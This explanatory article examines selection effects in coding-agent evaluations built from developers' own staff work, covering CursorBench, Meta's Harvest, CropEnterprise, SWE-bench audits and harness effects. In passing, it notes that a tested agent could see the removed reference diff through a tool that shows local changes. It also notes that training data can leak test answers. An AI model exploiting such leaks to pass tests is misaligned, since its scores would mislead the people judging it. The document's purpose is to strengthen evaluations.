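# Selection effects in AI evaluations built from a developer's own staff's usage

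## What is an evaluation built from a developer's own staff's work?

In an in-house evaluation, an organisation tests AI models on tasks from its own employees' daily work. Several companies that make or use AI programming tools keep such tests, and some publish the scores. Cursor, which sells a code editor with an AI assistant, includes one of its tasks in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). One of its engineers had a program that tries a scoring job up to three times. The second and third tries succeeded, but the program still reported that all three had failed. In three short lines, the engineer pointed the assistant to about 35 lines of code and the server logs, and asked it to find and fix the bug. The logs also contained unrelated warnings. The bug came from esbuild, a tool that translates newer code into an older form. It mishandled one language feature, so an error from an earlier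 try reappeared at the end. A model being tested receives the same short request, code and logs.

An evaluation is a set of tasks and a rule for judging the results. The evaluations here test a coding agent, which is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task in many steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. The model runs in a harness, the program that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness can change a score substantially. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7% on a reasoning test in one harness and 99.9% in another. The spread is smaller on programming tasks but still matters. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran four models in three harnesses each and saw one model's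 result shift by 8.4 percentage points.

An evaluation usually produces a solve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the judging rule. Some builders use only automatic tests, while others use a second AI model to grade the answer, so the same solve rate can mean different things on different evaluations.

Cursor's engineers program in Cursor. The software industry calls a company's use of its own product in its daily work dogfooding. It produces many real requests, but they come from a particular group of people and concern particular code. A selection effect is a difference between a measured figure and the true one caused by how the cases were chosen. Here, the true figure is the solve rate over a target population, which is all the work that a reader of the score wants to know about.

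### Why builders turned to their own staff

Until 2026, the standard tests for coding agents were the public benchmark SWE-bench and its descendants. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench works. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each issue was resolved by a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review. The agent sees the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the agent's changes resolve the issue without breaking anything else. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

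OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and gave each to at least six engineers. They found material faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific detail that the description left open. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

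OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but a selection effect makes this figure easy to misread. It audited 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tasks are more common in that group than in the full set of 500. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The second fault was contamination, the presence of test tasks, their answers or closely related material in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not name, and the model's written reasoning identified the software release in which the parameter had appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details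 of the problem text for some tasks. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, because a model trained on the answer has also been exposed to the unstated detail that the faulty test requires.

OpenAI at first advised other developers to move to a newer public test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken too. OpenAI traced part of the problem to the issues and pull requests the tasks were built from. People write these to work with one another, often through long exchanges, so the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always form a self-contained exercise.

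Companies that sell or deploy coding agents also complained that the public tasks did not resemble the work. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, objects that most such tests still consist of bug fixes. By Cursor's count, the median task in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version changes 7 to 10 lines of code, compared with 181 in Cursor's own test. The public task descriptions are also several times longer than what an engineer types to an assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, came within two points of GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Cursor considered that gap misleadingly narrow. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an account of Cursor's testing, gives the same motive, saying that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

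A company could instead try each model on live users. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues at Meta (2026) object in *REAP* that such experiments take weeks and may make the product worse for the people in them. Testing on recorded staff work is quicker and avoids several faults of the public tests. The code is private, so it is less likely to be in a model's training data, although a developer that trains its own models may have included it. The code is also recent, and the developer can replace old tasks with new ones, as Cursor does every few months. Each request already has an accepted answer, which is the change the engineer later committed.

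Permission is also simpler to get, because an employer ordinarily owns the code that its staff write at work, whereas developers make promises to customers about how they will handle their conversations. When OpenAI tested the safety of GPT-5.4 Thinking on conversations typical of its users, it first removed identifying details and worked within its privacy policy. However, Meta cannot release the tasks in its test because they contain proprietary code, so outsiders cannot check the sample for themselves.

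Four of these tests recur throughout what follows:

- CursorBench is Cursor's test, with tasks from its engineering team's sessions with the assistant. Many, though not all, concern the company's own code.
- Harvest is Meta's. It has 132 tasks from employees' requests to one internal assistant, and five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them.
- CropEnterprise, by Lu and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has 56 tasks. They come from 375 sessions over two months in a single internal repository, as programmers call a store of code.
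- OpenAI PRs asks a model to reproduce pull requests by OpenAI's employees.

The contents of these evaluations differ more than the common complaint about public tests suggests. The median change in Harvest is 39 lines, which Jha and colleagues call comparable to SWE-bench, and 32 of the 56 tasks in CropEnterprise are bug fixes. CursorBench has large, open-ended tasks, but not every evaluation built from staff work does.

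### Three questions and their target populations

A manager at the company that built the test may want to know which model suits the company's own staff. The target population is then the work those staff will give an agent over the coming months, in the same code and with the same tools. Jha and colleagues built Harvest for decisions like this. Three of the five models they tested scored within about one percentage point of each other, too close to separate, and the other two scored clearly lower, which is enough for a shortlist. The manager also needs less accuracy than other readers do, because an error that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the choice.

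Cursor publishes a table of CursorBench scores, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects results from many tests, republishes them for a general readership. Outsiders want to know how good a model is for developers in general, which widens the target population to include programmers at banks, hospitals and game studios, students, and people who have never worked with an agent before. The way Cursor gathers its tasks does not ensure that they represent these people's work. Cursor describes the tasks in its table as coming "from real Cursor sessions", which could equally mean customers' sessions, whereas Jain specifies the sessions of Cursor's own engineering team.

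An AI laboratory can also use such a test to find out whether AI can do the laboratory's own work. In its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI says a key goal is to measure "if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer". The target population is everything those engineers do. The laboratory's own pull requests are a much better sample of that work than tasks from programmers in general, although an engineer's job also includes work that never ends in a pull request. OpenAI has since changed its set of tests, and for GPT-5.6 it used 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments.

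The same feature of a sample can therefore make an evaluation more useful to one reader and less useful to another. The most common language in Harvest's tasks is Hack, which Meta created and few other companies use. A manager at Meta would find a test with little Hack in it skewed. But the Hack tasks are little help in predicting how a model would do at a bank whose systems run on Java, or at a laboratory that does its research in Python.

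### How the mix of tasks sets the score

Suppose that every task belongs to one kind, such as bug fixes or new features. Write *q*ₖ for the share of kind *k* in the sample and *r*ₖ for the agent's solve rate on that kind. The expected score *S* is the sum, over all kinds, of the share in the sample times the solve rate:

E[*S*] = Σₖ *q*ₖ · *r*ₖ

The figure that the reader wants, *T*, has the same form, with the shares *p*ₖ of the target population in place of those of the sample: *T* = Σₖ *p*ₖ · *r*ₖ. Subtracting one from the other gives the error that comes from the mix:

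E[*S*] − *T* = Σₖ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ) · *r*ₖ

The example below shows how large this can be. The sample shares are CropEnterprise's, while the target shares and solve rates are invented. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

| Kind of task | Share in the sample | Share in the target population | Agent A's solve rate | Agent B's solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixes | 57% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
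| New features | 39% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Refactoring | 4% | 35% | 30% | 50% |

Agent A scores 51% on the sample and agent B scores 50%, so A looks slightly better. In the target population, A would solve about 42% of the tasks and B would still solve 50%. The sample overstates A's score by about nine points and ranks the two agents in the wrong order. If agents have different strengths, a skewed mix of tasks can mislead even a reader who cares only about the ranking.

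Agent B's score does not change, because B does equally well on every kind of task. An unusual mix of tasks distorts a score only if the agent's solve rate is higher or lower on the kinds of task that are over- or underrepresented. An objection to an in-house test therefore needs evidence that agents do better or worse on the work that makes the developer's staff unusual, not just evidence that the staff are unusual.

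The formula also assumes that an agent fixes bugs at the same rate in every codebase, which is often false. An agent may find a fault more easily in the builder's tidy, well-tested code than in a neglected system elsewhere, or it may have been trained on code like the builder's. The sample then gives the wrong *r*ₖ for the target population, and correcting the shares would not fix the score. Dividing the tasks more finely, into bug fixes in well-tested code and bug fixes in neglected code, lets the builder correct part of this error by adjusting the shares, but only if the sample contains some tasks of each kind. A company with no neglected code cannot supply tasks of the second kind.

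The word "expected" covers another source of error, chance. With 132 tasks and a solve rate near one half, chance differences in which tasks entered the sample move the score by about four percentage points in either direction. Ten times as many tasks from the same engineers would cut this error by roughly two thirds but would not change the selection effect.

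## How does recorded work become a test task, and what drops out?

An engineer's recorded work can become a test task only if there is a request, the code as it stood before the work, and some way to judge a new attempt. Much recorded work lacks at least one of these, so builders leave it out. The remaining tasks can therefore differ from the engineers' ordinary work, even if the builder started with every conversation its staff ever had.

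Meta's staff have published a detailed account of the process in two versions of one paper. The earlier version, *ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), reported that four models solved between 53.2% and 72.2% of the tasks. The later version, *REAP*, is named after the method and calls the test Harvest. Solve rates on Harvest were lower, at 42.9% to 58.2%. The versions differ in their tasks and number of models, so a reader cannot tell from the two ranges whether harder tasks, stricter tests or something else lowered the scores.

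### From a conversation to a merged change

REAP starts from conversations between Meta's employees and an AI assistant in their code editor. For each conversation, it looks for the diff (the set of code changes) that followed. It links the two using the editor's log, which records every keystroke and which AI-written text the engineer accepted and kept. In the first version of the test, the assistant had written every character of about 65% of the diffs.

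A diff counts only if reviewers approved it and the engineer merged it into the main copy of the code. This excludes every attempt that produced no merged code. Some of those were questions or experiments that nobody meant to keep. Others were jobs on which the assistant failed and the engineer gave up, and excluding them affects how hard the remaining tasks are.

In June 2026, about a third of the conversations in which a user sent Cursor's cloud agents a single message led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those. Only about 22% of such conversations therefore produced merged code, and a pipeline like Meta's would find nothing to use in the rest. These figures are only a rough guide, because they describe Cursor's users rather than Meta's staff and include an unknown number of questions that needed no code.

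REAP also requires each diff to come from a single conversation. If an engineer planned a feature in one conversation and built it in another, neither request would describe the whole change, and an agent that saw only one would have to guess the rest. The rule avoids that unfairness by discarding work that took several conversations.

The engineer must have sent only one message in the conversation, after which the assistant changed the code without further help. A longer conversation would be hard to replay, because someone or something would have to play the engineer and answer the new agent's questions. This requirement excludes long debugging and work that an engineer refined step by step. Jha and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that these exchanges represent "a qualitatively harder class of agentic behavior". Longer conversations may also be the most likely to end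 in accepted code. Among Cursor's users, more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and developers merged 59% of those pull requests. Close to half of these conversations therefore produced merged code, about twice the share for single messages.

The tester must next recreate the code as it was before the engineer's change. On a small project, they can go back to an old copy. But Meta works in a monorepo, a very large repository that holds most of a company's software, and many of its tools work only with recent code. Code search indexes the latest version, and some command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days. Meta therefore takes today's code and removes the engineer's diff. If someone has since edited the same lines, the removal can fail, and REAP drops the task. As a result, REAP probably underrepresents code that many people are changing at once,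 as well as older work, which colleagues have had more time to build on.

Removing a diff can also leave a trace. If the agent has a tool that displays local changes, it could see the removal, which is the right answer in reverse.

### Choosing the requests and the tests

A language model reads the remaining requests and removes those whose results an automatic test cannot judge. These include requests to write documentation, change the look of a screen, write tests, or investigate a problem without fixing it. Other rules remove messages that software generated from a template, such as a standard request to summarise a conversation. REAP also discards any request that mentions the engineer's own diff by number, because an agent could look up the diff and copy it. This rule also excludes some everyday work, because engineers often give the number when they ask the assistant to repair failed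 checks on an open diff.

Running all of Meta's tests on every attempt would be impractical, so REAP next retrieves a small set of candidate tests for each diff, leaving out those already known to be unreliable. A second model-based filter reads the code and judges whether the diff could affect each candidate. REAP runs the remaining tests on the code with and without the diff to find fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the right change and pass after it. It runs each test three times before admitting it. The early runs are meant to absorb temporary faults in Meta's systems, and the last must show a stable result.

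These precautions matter because a test can fail by accident. Suppose a test fails on the old code because a server is briefly down, and passes on the new code because the server is back. It looks like a fail-to-pass test, although the engineer's change had nothing to do with the result. When a model attempts the task weeks later, the server is up, so the test passes and the model gets credit for a solution even if it changes nothing.

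If a share *f* of the tasks rest entirely on such tests, and an agent solves a share *r* of the sound ones, its measured solve rate is

*f* + (1 − *f*) · *r*

If one task in ten is accidental, an agent that solves 50% of the sound tasks scores 55%, and one that solves 20% scores 28%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 27. An accidental test does less harm when the same task also has a genuine test that the agent must pass. Meta checked for the problem in the first version by running an agent that made no edits, which solved 0.0% of the tasks. Unreliable tests can also lower a score by failing correct code.

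About a quarter of the tasks in the first version had no fail-to-pass test, only tests that passed both before and after the change. An agent could pass those tests by doing nothing, so Meta excluded these tasks when it compared the models. This made the comparison sounder, but changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour, including much refactoring, are more likely to be excluded because they are less likely to have a fail-to-pass test.

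### How well the filters work

The later version of *REAP* reports that its two model-based filters agreed with human annotators in 87% and 86% of the cases checked. The first version reported 97% agreement for the request filter, on 30 requests, and 80% for the test filter, on 15 pairs of a diff and a test. Two of the paper's authors did the annotation. Twelve agreements out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%, so the later version's higher figure for the test filter is weak evidence that that filter improved.

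In the first version, the filter and the annotators disagreed about only one request. An engineer had reported a possible bug after a recent diff without asking for a fix. The filter classed the message as a bug fix, but the annotators thought the engineer wanted to know whether the new behaviour was intentional. Short messages like this are common in real use, and deciding whether they count as tasks requires judging what the writer wanted.

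Agreement with humans shows that a filter applies its rule correctly, not that the rule keeps a fair sample. Even a perfect filter would still remove every documentation task. Jha and colleagues name two kinds of work that the filter on tests keeps too rarely. It keeps about 60% of the tasks that remove dead code (code that no longer does anything), because deleting such code seldom makes a failing test pass. It keeps about 84% of feature requests, probably because the tests for a new feature often sit in new files that the filter has trouble connecting to the diff. Both percentages cover only losses inside the pipeline, and a far smaller share of all such work at Meta ends up in Harvest.

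Tens of thousands of diffs yielded 132 tasks. If the pool held 20,000 diffs, about one in 150 became a task. The pool already excluded any work that engineers had abandoned. Jha and colleagues think that Harvest is "likely skewed toward cleaner, better-specified tasks", and that its solve rates do not represent the assistant's traffic as a whole.

### When discarding work distorts the score

Discarding most of the work does not by itself distort a score. Let *p*ₖ again be the share of kind *k* in the target population, and let *a*ₖ be the share of that kind that the pipeline admits. The share of kind *k* in the sample is then

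*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ · *a*ₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ · *a*ⱼ

However few tasks are left, the sample has a different mix from the recorded work only if the pipeline admits some kinds of task at a higher rate than others.

The two published retention rates have little effect on the score by themselves. If dead-code removal made up 10% of the work, feature requests 40% and bug fixes 50%, and the filter on tests removed no bug fixes, the sample would be about 7% dead-code removal, 37% feature requests and 56% bug fixes. Even if agents' success rate were 20 percentage points higher on bug fixes than on everything else, this shift would raise the score by only about one point.

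Losses that depend on how clearly an engineer wrote the request could matter much more. If half of all requests are clear and half are vague, and an agent solves 60% of the clear ones and 30% of the vague ones, its true solve rate is 45%. But if the pipeline admits 2% of the clear requests and 0.5% of the vague ones, 80% of the tasks will be clear and the agent will score 54%. These rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would require sorting both the discarded and the surviving requests into clear and vague.

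Unlike a skew in the choice of staff or code, this skew also affects the builder's own decisions, because the missing work is done by the people for whom the manager is choosing a model. A model that is good at working out what a hurried engineer meant gets little credit for it on Harvest. The score also provides no evidence about documentation work, because the pipeline excludes all of it.

### Joining sessions into larger pieces of work

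SessionFarmer, the method behind CropEnterprise, handles long conversations differently. Lu and colleagues, who published it in November 2026, try to recover a whole piece of work (an "episode") from all the conversations with a coding agent ("sessions") in which a developer discussed it.

A log takes a snapshot of the code at every commit, the point at which a developer saves a set of changes, and lists the sessions open at that moment. An open session may have nothing to do with the code, for example if the developer was asking a side question in another window. SessionFarmer first groups neighbouring commits that are at most 24 hours apart and share a session. A language model then reads each session alongside the code and votes on whether it contributed, citing messages or edits as evidence. The session is kept only if all three votes are positive. Finally, two separate runs of the model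 divide each group into episodes with one goal each, and an episode is kept only if both runs choose the same first and last commit.

CropEnterprise ended up with about one task for every seven sessions. Lu and colleagues don't publish the losses at each stage for this private set, but they do for CropChat, a companion test they built from public coding sessions using the same method.

| Stage in building CropChat | What remained | Main reasons for the losses |
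| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded sessions | 5,851 sessions | |
| Usable sessions | 3,805 sessions | Unsuitable licence (964), log not in the format of the agent Claude Code (919) |
| Groups of related commits | 2,708 groups | None, as this stage only sorts the commits |
| Groups with a confirmed session | 1,367 groups | No session that had clearly contributed to the code (1,393 groups) |
| Episodes | 356 episodes | No suitable episode (863 groups), disagreement between the two runs (91), technical failures and limits (74) |
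| Suitable episodes in a working environment | 337 episodes | Too many sessions (13), unsuitable size (3), duplicates (2), failed set-up (1) |
| Tasks with a checked description | 275 tasks | Original code of poor quality (34), faulty description (27), incomplete evidence (1) |
| Finished tasks | 242 tasks | Conflict between the code and the description (18), no valid tests (12), limits on cost (3) |

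Most of the losses come early, when the model matches conversations to the code they produced and screens the results for suitability as tasks. An episode must change between 100 and 5,000 lines, not counting tests, and must do more than update documentation. In one project, a change of fewer than 70 lines dropped out because it was too small, while two larger changes from the same 20 hours of work became candidates.

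The size limit makes SessionFarmer's tasks very different from Meta's. Half of Harvest's tasks change 39 lines or fewer, so SessionFarmer would reject most of Harvest as too small. REAP would reject most of SessionFarmer's tasks because it accepts only conversations with one message, and 87.6% of tasks across CropEnterprise and CropChat rest partly on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the first message. If both methods processed the same company's logs, they would produce two tests with hardly any tasks in common, and both builders could truthfully say their test was drawn from real work.

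SessionFarmer uses a language model to read the whole episode and write a new description containing every requirement that still held at the end. The agent under test gets this description instead of the old conversation. To see how much of the conversation the description needs, Lu and colleagues rewrote the descriptions for 34 CropChat tasks that spanned several sessions. Descriptions based on the first message fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for the first session and 75% for the whole episode. They attribute the remaining gap to strict grading and to questions in the conversation that did not concern the code.

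REAP selects conversations in which the engineer needed only one message, whereas this experiment used work spread over several sessions, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the requirements are missing from Harvest's requests. The rewriting has its own drawback, though. The median description in CropChat is almost 350 words long, and no developer typed it. The difficult work stays in the test, but the agent no longer has to discover halfway through that the developer wanted something else.

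Writing new tests also keeps tasks that REAP would lose for lack of a ready-made test. In 57.9% of CropChat's tasks, the original change touched no test files, so a method that relied on developers' own new tests would have little to work with. SessionFarmer has a model write tests, then tries them on deliberately broken versions of the correct code and on a fresh attempt by another agent. For 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision at this stage, Lu and colleagues had a stronger model judge which solutions were correct. The final tests wrongly rejected 34% of the correct solutions from one agent and 49% from another, down from 68% and 81% before the revision, and they accepted 24% and 30% of the incorrect ones. The error rate over all 242 tasks is probably lower, since these 30 were the ones whose first drafts were faulty, but tasks without ready-made tests are still graded less reliably.

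The method also drops work whose original code was poor. Before a task enters the test, a model grades the developer's own solution for clarity, design and fit with the rest of the project, and 34 of the 309 CropChat tasks that reached this point failed. Projects full of hasty code would lose more tasks than tidy ones, even though they may be where an agent helps most. Less common programming languages also lost a larger share of their candidates. Between the 356 episodes and the 242 finished tasks, TypeScript lost 28%, Rust lost 45%, and the smaller languages together lost more than half. The counts are small and many tasks come from the same few projects, so this is only weak evidence that the later checks favour some languages.

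Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed a random 28 of CropEnterprise's 56 tasks, two engineers per task. They accepted the episode's boundaries in 94.6% of reviews and the description in every review that reached it. This is good evidence that the surviving tasks are real pieces of work. The engineers did not review the discarded sessions, so their answers don't show whether the method discards good tasks or a particular kind of task. Meta's first check of its request filter covered only 30 requests, but it was more informative on this point because the filter had rejected half of them.

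### What Cursor keeps and what it leaves unsaid

Cursor builds test tasks from committed code. Jain explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces the code back to the request that produced it, which gives Cursor both a request and a reference answer. Work abandoned before a commit can't be traced this way, so it is missing here too. Jain also notes that every task in CursorBench-3, the March 2026 version, fits within a single session. By comparison, about 14% of the tasks in CropEnterprise span several sessions.

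Cursor differs most from Meta in how it treats vague requests. Cursor has AI agents grade the results, so a task does not need a fail-to-pass test or a request that permits only one solution. Anthropic describes one task that consists of a stack trace (the list of active functions that a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to detect the mistake. REAP's filters tend to remove requests like these.

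Cursor's sample isn't neutral either. Epoch AI describes the tasks as designed to be ambiguous and to involve several files, which suggests that Cursor leaves out many of the small, clear requests its engineers make. Its procedure seems to favour unclear requests, unlike Meta's, which favours clear ones. The proportion of clear and unclear requests in either company's daily work is unknown.

Cursor also chooses tasks for their difficulty. The typical task roughly doubled in size between the first and third versions of CursorBench, which Jain attributes to the company adding harder problems. Engineers' work may also have grown, since Cursor reports that the median pull request among its users more than doubled in size during 2026. But a builder that deliberately adds harder tasks cannot use the test to measure how much harder the work has become.

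Cursor Blame cannot account for every task either. According to Cursor (2026), CursorBench 3.0 consisted of edits, refactoring and bug fixes, and version 3.1 added planning, code review, finding bugs and understanding a codebase. An engineer who asks how a piece of code works may commit nothing afterwards, so there is no code to trace back to the question. The additions cover work that Meta's pipeline excludes, but Cursor has not explained how it finds these tasks or how it decides what the right answer is.

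In its descriptions of the test, Cursor also does not say how many tasks there are, how many engineers' sessions supplied them, how many sessions it started with, or how many it rejected at each step. Jain writes that many tasks come from the company's own code and "controlled sources", but does not say what those sources are. If five enthusiastic engineers supplied most of the tasks, their habits would shape the score, and outsiders would have no way to know.

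The missing task count also makes the scores hard to compare. Cursor warns readers that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but which differences are too small depends on the number of tasks. Chance would move a score near one half by about five points either way with 100 tasks, and by 1.6 points with 1,000. In the table for CursorBench 4.1, from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 3.3 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate scores. Without the number of tasks or the results on each one, though, readers can't tell whether the lead is larger than chance would produce.

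## How do the builder's own code and tools shape the score?

Even a task that passes every filter depends on the builder's stack, meaning the languages, libraries, build tools and internal services behind its software. Two models with equal general skill can score differently on the task if one was trained on more code like the builder's or works better in the builder's harness.

### Programming languages

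Hack is the most common language in Harvest, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. SWE-bench is all Python, and CropEnterprise comes from a single TypeScript repository. A model's skill at Python therefore matters for every SWE-bench task, some Harvest tasks, and few or none of the CropEnterprise tasks.

Solve rates can differ greatly between programming languages. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports that one model solved 75% of the Rust tasks and 37% of the Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test covering nine languages. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 38 percentage points, even with only 43 Rust tasks and 42 Go tasks, though it could easily produce a gap of ten.

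Other tests rank the languages differently. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), models did best on Java and worst on Rust. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), most models did comparatively well on Go. Each test takes its tasks from its own selection of projects, so a low score in Go may come from a few difficult Go projects rather than from the language. A reader therefore can't correct an in-house score by looking up how hard each language is for AI.

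*RepoLaunch* suggests that models may do better in languages with more training data. If so, Hack should be hard, because it is rare outside Meta. But Hack grew out of PHP, a common language, and some skill probably carries over. The *SWE-Trail* model solved 72% of its PHP tasks. *SWE-Trail* also found that the largest gain between two versions of its model was in C, although only three of the 300 issues behind the training data were in C. Jha and colleagues don't report Harvest's solve rates by language, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much the Hack tasks raise or lower the overall rate.

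### One repository or many

The repository behind CropEnterprise has 1,592 source files and about 473,000 lines of code, while the median public repository in CropChat has 131 files. Some company repositories are far larger. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, took tasks from two company monorepos that averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in open-source repositories. An agent can't read everything in a monorepo that large, so its score depends partly on how well it finds the right files.

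Repositories also differ in ways other than size. Solve rates in *SWE-Bench Pro* varied considerably between repositories, though less for the strongest models. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to reach a decision in public projects. Across the same repositories, the between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. This comparison suggests that slow maintainers are not the whole explanation, though waiting time does not measure correctness.

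This matters most for a test built from one repository. Suppose that an agent's true solve rate varies across companies' repositories with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of τ. If a test takes *n* tasks evenly from *R* repositories and the average solve rate is *r*, the typical error in its score, as an estimate of the average over all companies, is roughly

√(τ² / *R* + *r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

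If τ is 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and *r* is 20%, the typical error with 56 tasks from one repository is about 11 points. Ten times as many tasks from the same repository would reduce it only to about 10, but 56 tasks from ten repositories would reduce it to about 6. A manager at the company that owns the repository can leave out the first term, because the staff will keep working in that code. The manager's error is about 5 points, and more tasks do reduce it.

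### A task about building AI

The CursorBench task with the three retries shows how an AI company's business affects what its tests contain. The reported fault is in a file named `executeScoringRollout.ts`. Cursor uses "rollout" to mean an agent's complete attempt at a task, so the program seems to grade attempts by AI models, and few programmers outside AI companies maintain anything like it.

The fault is less specialised. On each try, the program opens a record of the scoring job with `using`, a recent language feature that closes a resource automatically when the code has finished with it. esbuild translated this into older code that stored any error in a variable shared by all the tries, and didn't clear it between them. After a failed try, esbuild's clean-up code therefore raised the old error again, even if the next try succeeded. The engineer's own code was correct, so an agent has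 to consider what esbuild did to it.

An agent can find this bug without knowing anything about AI. Esbuild is a public tool, and a web developer at a shop or a newspaper could run into the same bug. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the task than its subject suggests, provided their agents can also read server logs.

Cursor describes a second task that depends more on its product. The agent has to write a program that searches hundreds of chat responses for a subtle fault in how they stream to the user, and work out for itself what a normal response looks like. Cursor also reports that newer versions of the test include more experiment monitoring and data analysis. But two tasks picked by the company as illustrations can't show how much of CursorBench concerns building AI.

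### Tools and written guidance

Meta's engineers refer to internal systems, such as the one that switches features on and off, by names they do not explain. A model from outside the company has to look up names that a colleague would know, so its score depends on what its tools can find.

Jha and colleagues compared two harnesses on Harvest. The basic one had simple search and a few other tools. The richer one had about three times as many tools, including code navigation, error checks, automatic formatting and internal knowledge search. It solved more tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, searches made up 31% of tool calls in the basic harness and 13% in the richer one.

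They also gave the agent context files, in which Meta's developers describe the company's coding conventions, build system and common patterns. In the basic harness, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 percentage points, or about eight of the 132 tasks, and made runs about 32% slower. With the files, the agent began to use specialised tools, such as commands that run only the relevant tests. The number of runs that hit the step limit also fell from seven to four, which can explain less than half of the gain.

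The files did not raise the score in the richer harness and sometimes lowered it slightly, probably because its tools already provided the same information. A low score on private code can therefore result from missing guidance or poor search tools as much as from a weak model. A company with neither guidance nor good search tools will probably get results closer to those of the basic harness.

When Lu and colleagues ran four models on CropChat, one model's score shifted by 8.4 points between harnesses, and the other three models' scores shifted much less.

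| Model | Codex | OpenCode | Pi | Difference between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% | 8.4 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.3% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.4% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 1.1 points |

Kimi K3 ran out of time on 12.7% of its attempts in Pi, compared with 6.1% in Codex. It also passed the tests less often in Pi when it finished, so the time limit explains only part of the gap in its pass rates.

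Results also vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%.

Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With one model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it does not continue an answer that reaches the length limit. With another model, OpenCode led one of those harnesses by 14 points on the hard tasks.

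Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found an exception large enough to reverse a ranking. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in a harness called OpenHands, but in another harness, Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. They counted only one run per task, but chance probably doesn't explain Claude solving 17 fewer tasks in Pi. If reruns changed about 13% of outcomes here too, about eight tasks would change, and the gains and losses would partly cancel out. One likely cause is that Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes blocks the whole attempt. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limit on more than half of its commands.

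The effect of a harness can also depend on the programming language. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test of long changes to large software systems, Claude Opus 5 solved 32% of the Python tasks in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 8% in OpenCode. The harnesses' ranking varied by language.

For most pairs of models, the builder's choice of harness probably changes the score by no more than a few points, but for some it decides which model comes first. A manager can deal with this by testing models in the harness the staff will use. Outsiders need to check whether the test used the same harness they have.

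### The company's own conventions

Code can work and still break a team's rules on naming, layout or structure. Lu and colleagues therefore grade the agents' solutions on clarity, design and fit with the repository, using the same check as for the developers' own code. A language model grades each solution three times, giving up to two points for each quality. A solution fails if its median total is below three out of six, or if at least two gradings give zero for the same quality.

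This check rejected 13 of the 103 solutions that passed the tests on CropEnterprise, or 12.6%. On the public tasks in CropChat, it rejected 50 of 2,423, or 2.1%. The choice of model does not explain the difference. Only GPT-5.6 Terra attempted the enterprise tasks, while the public figure covers four models, but Terra's rate on the public tasks was also low, at about 1.7% when calculated from the published percentages.

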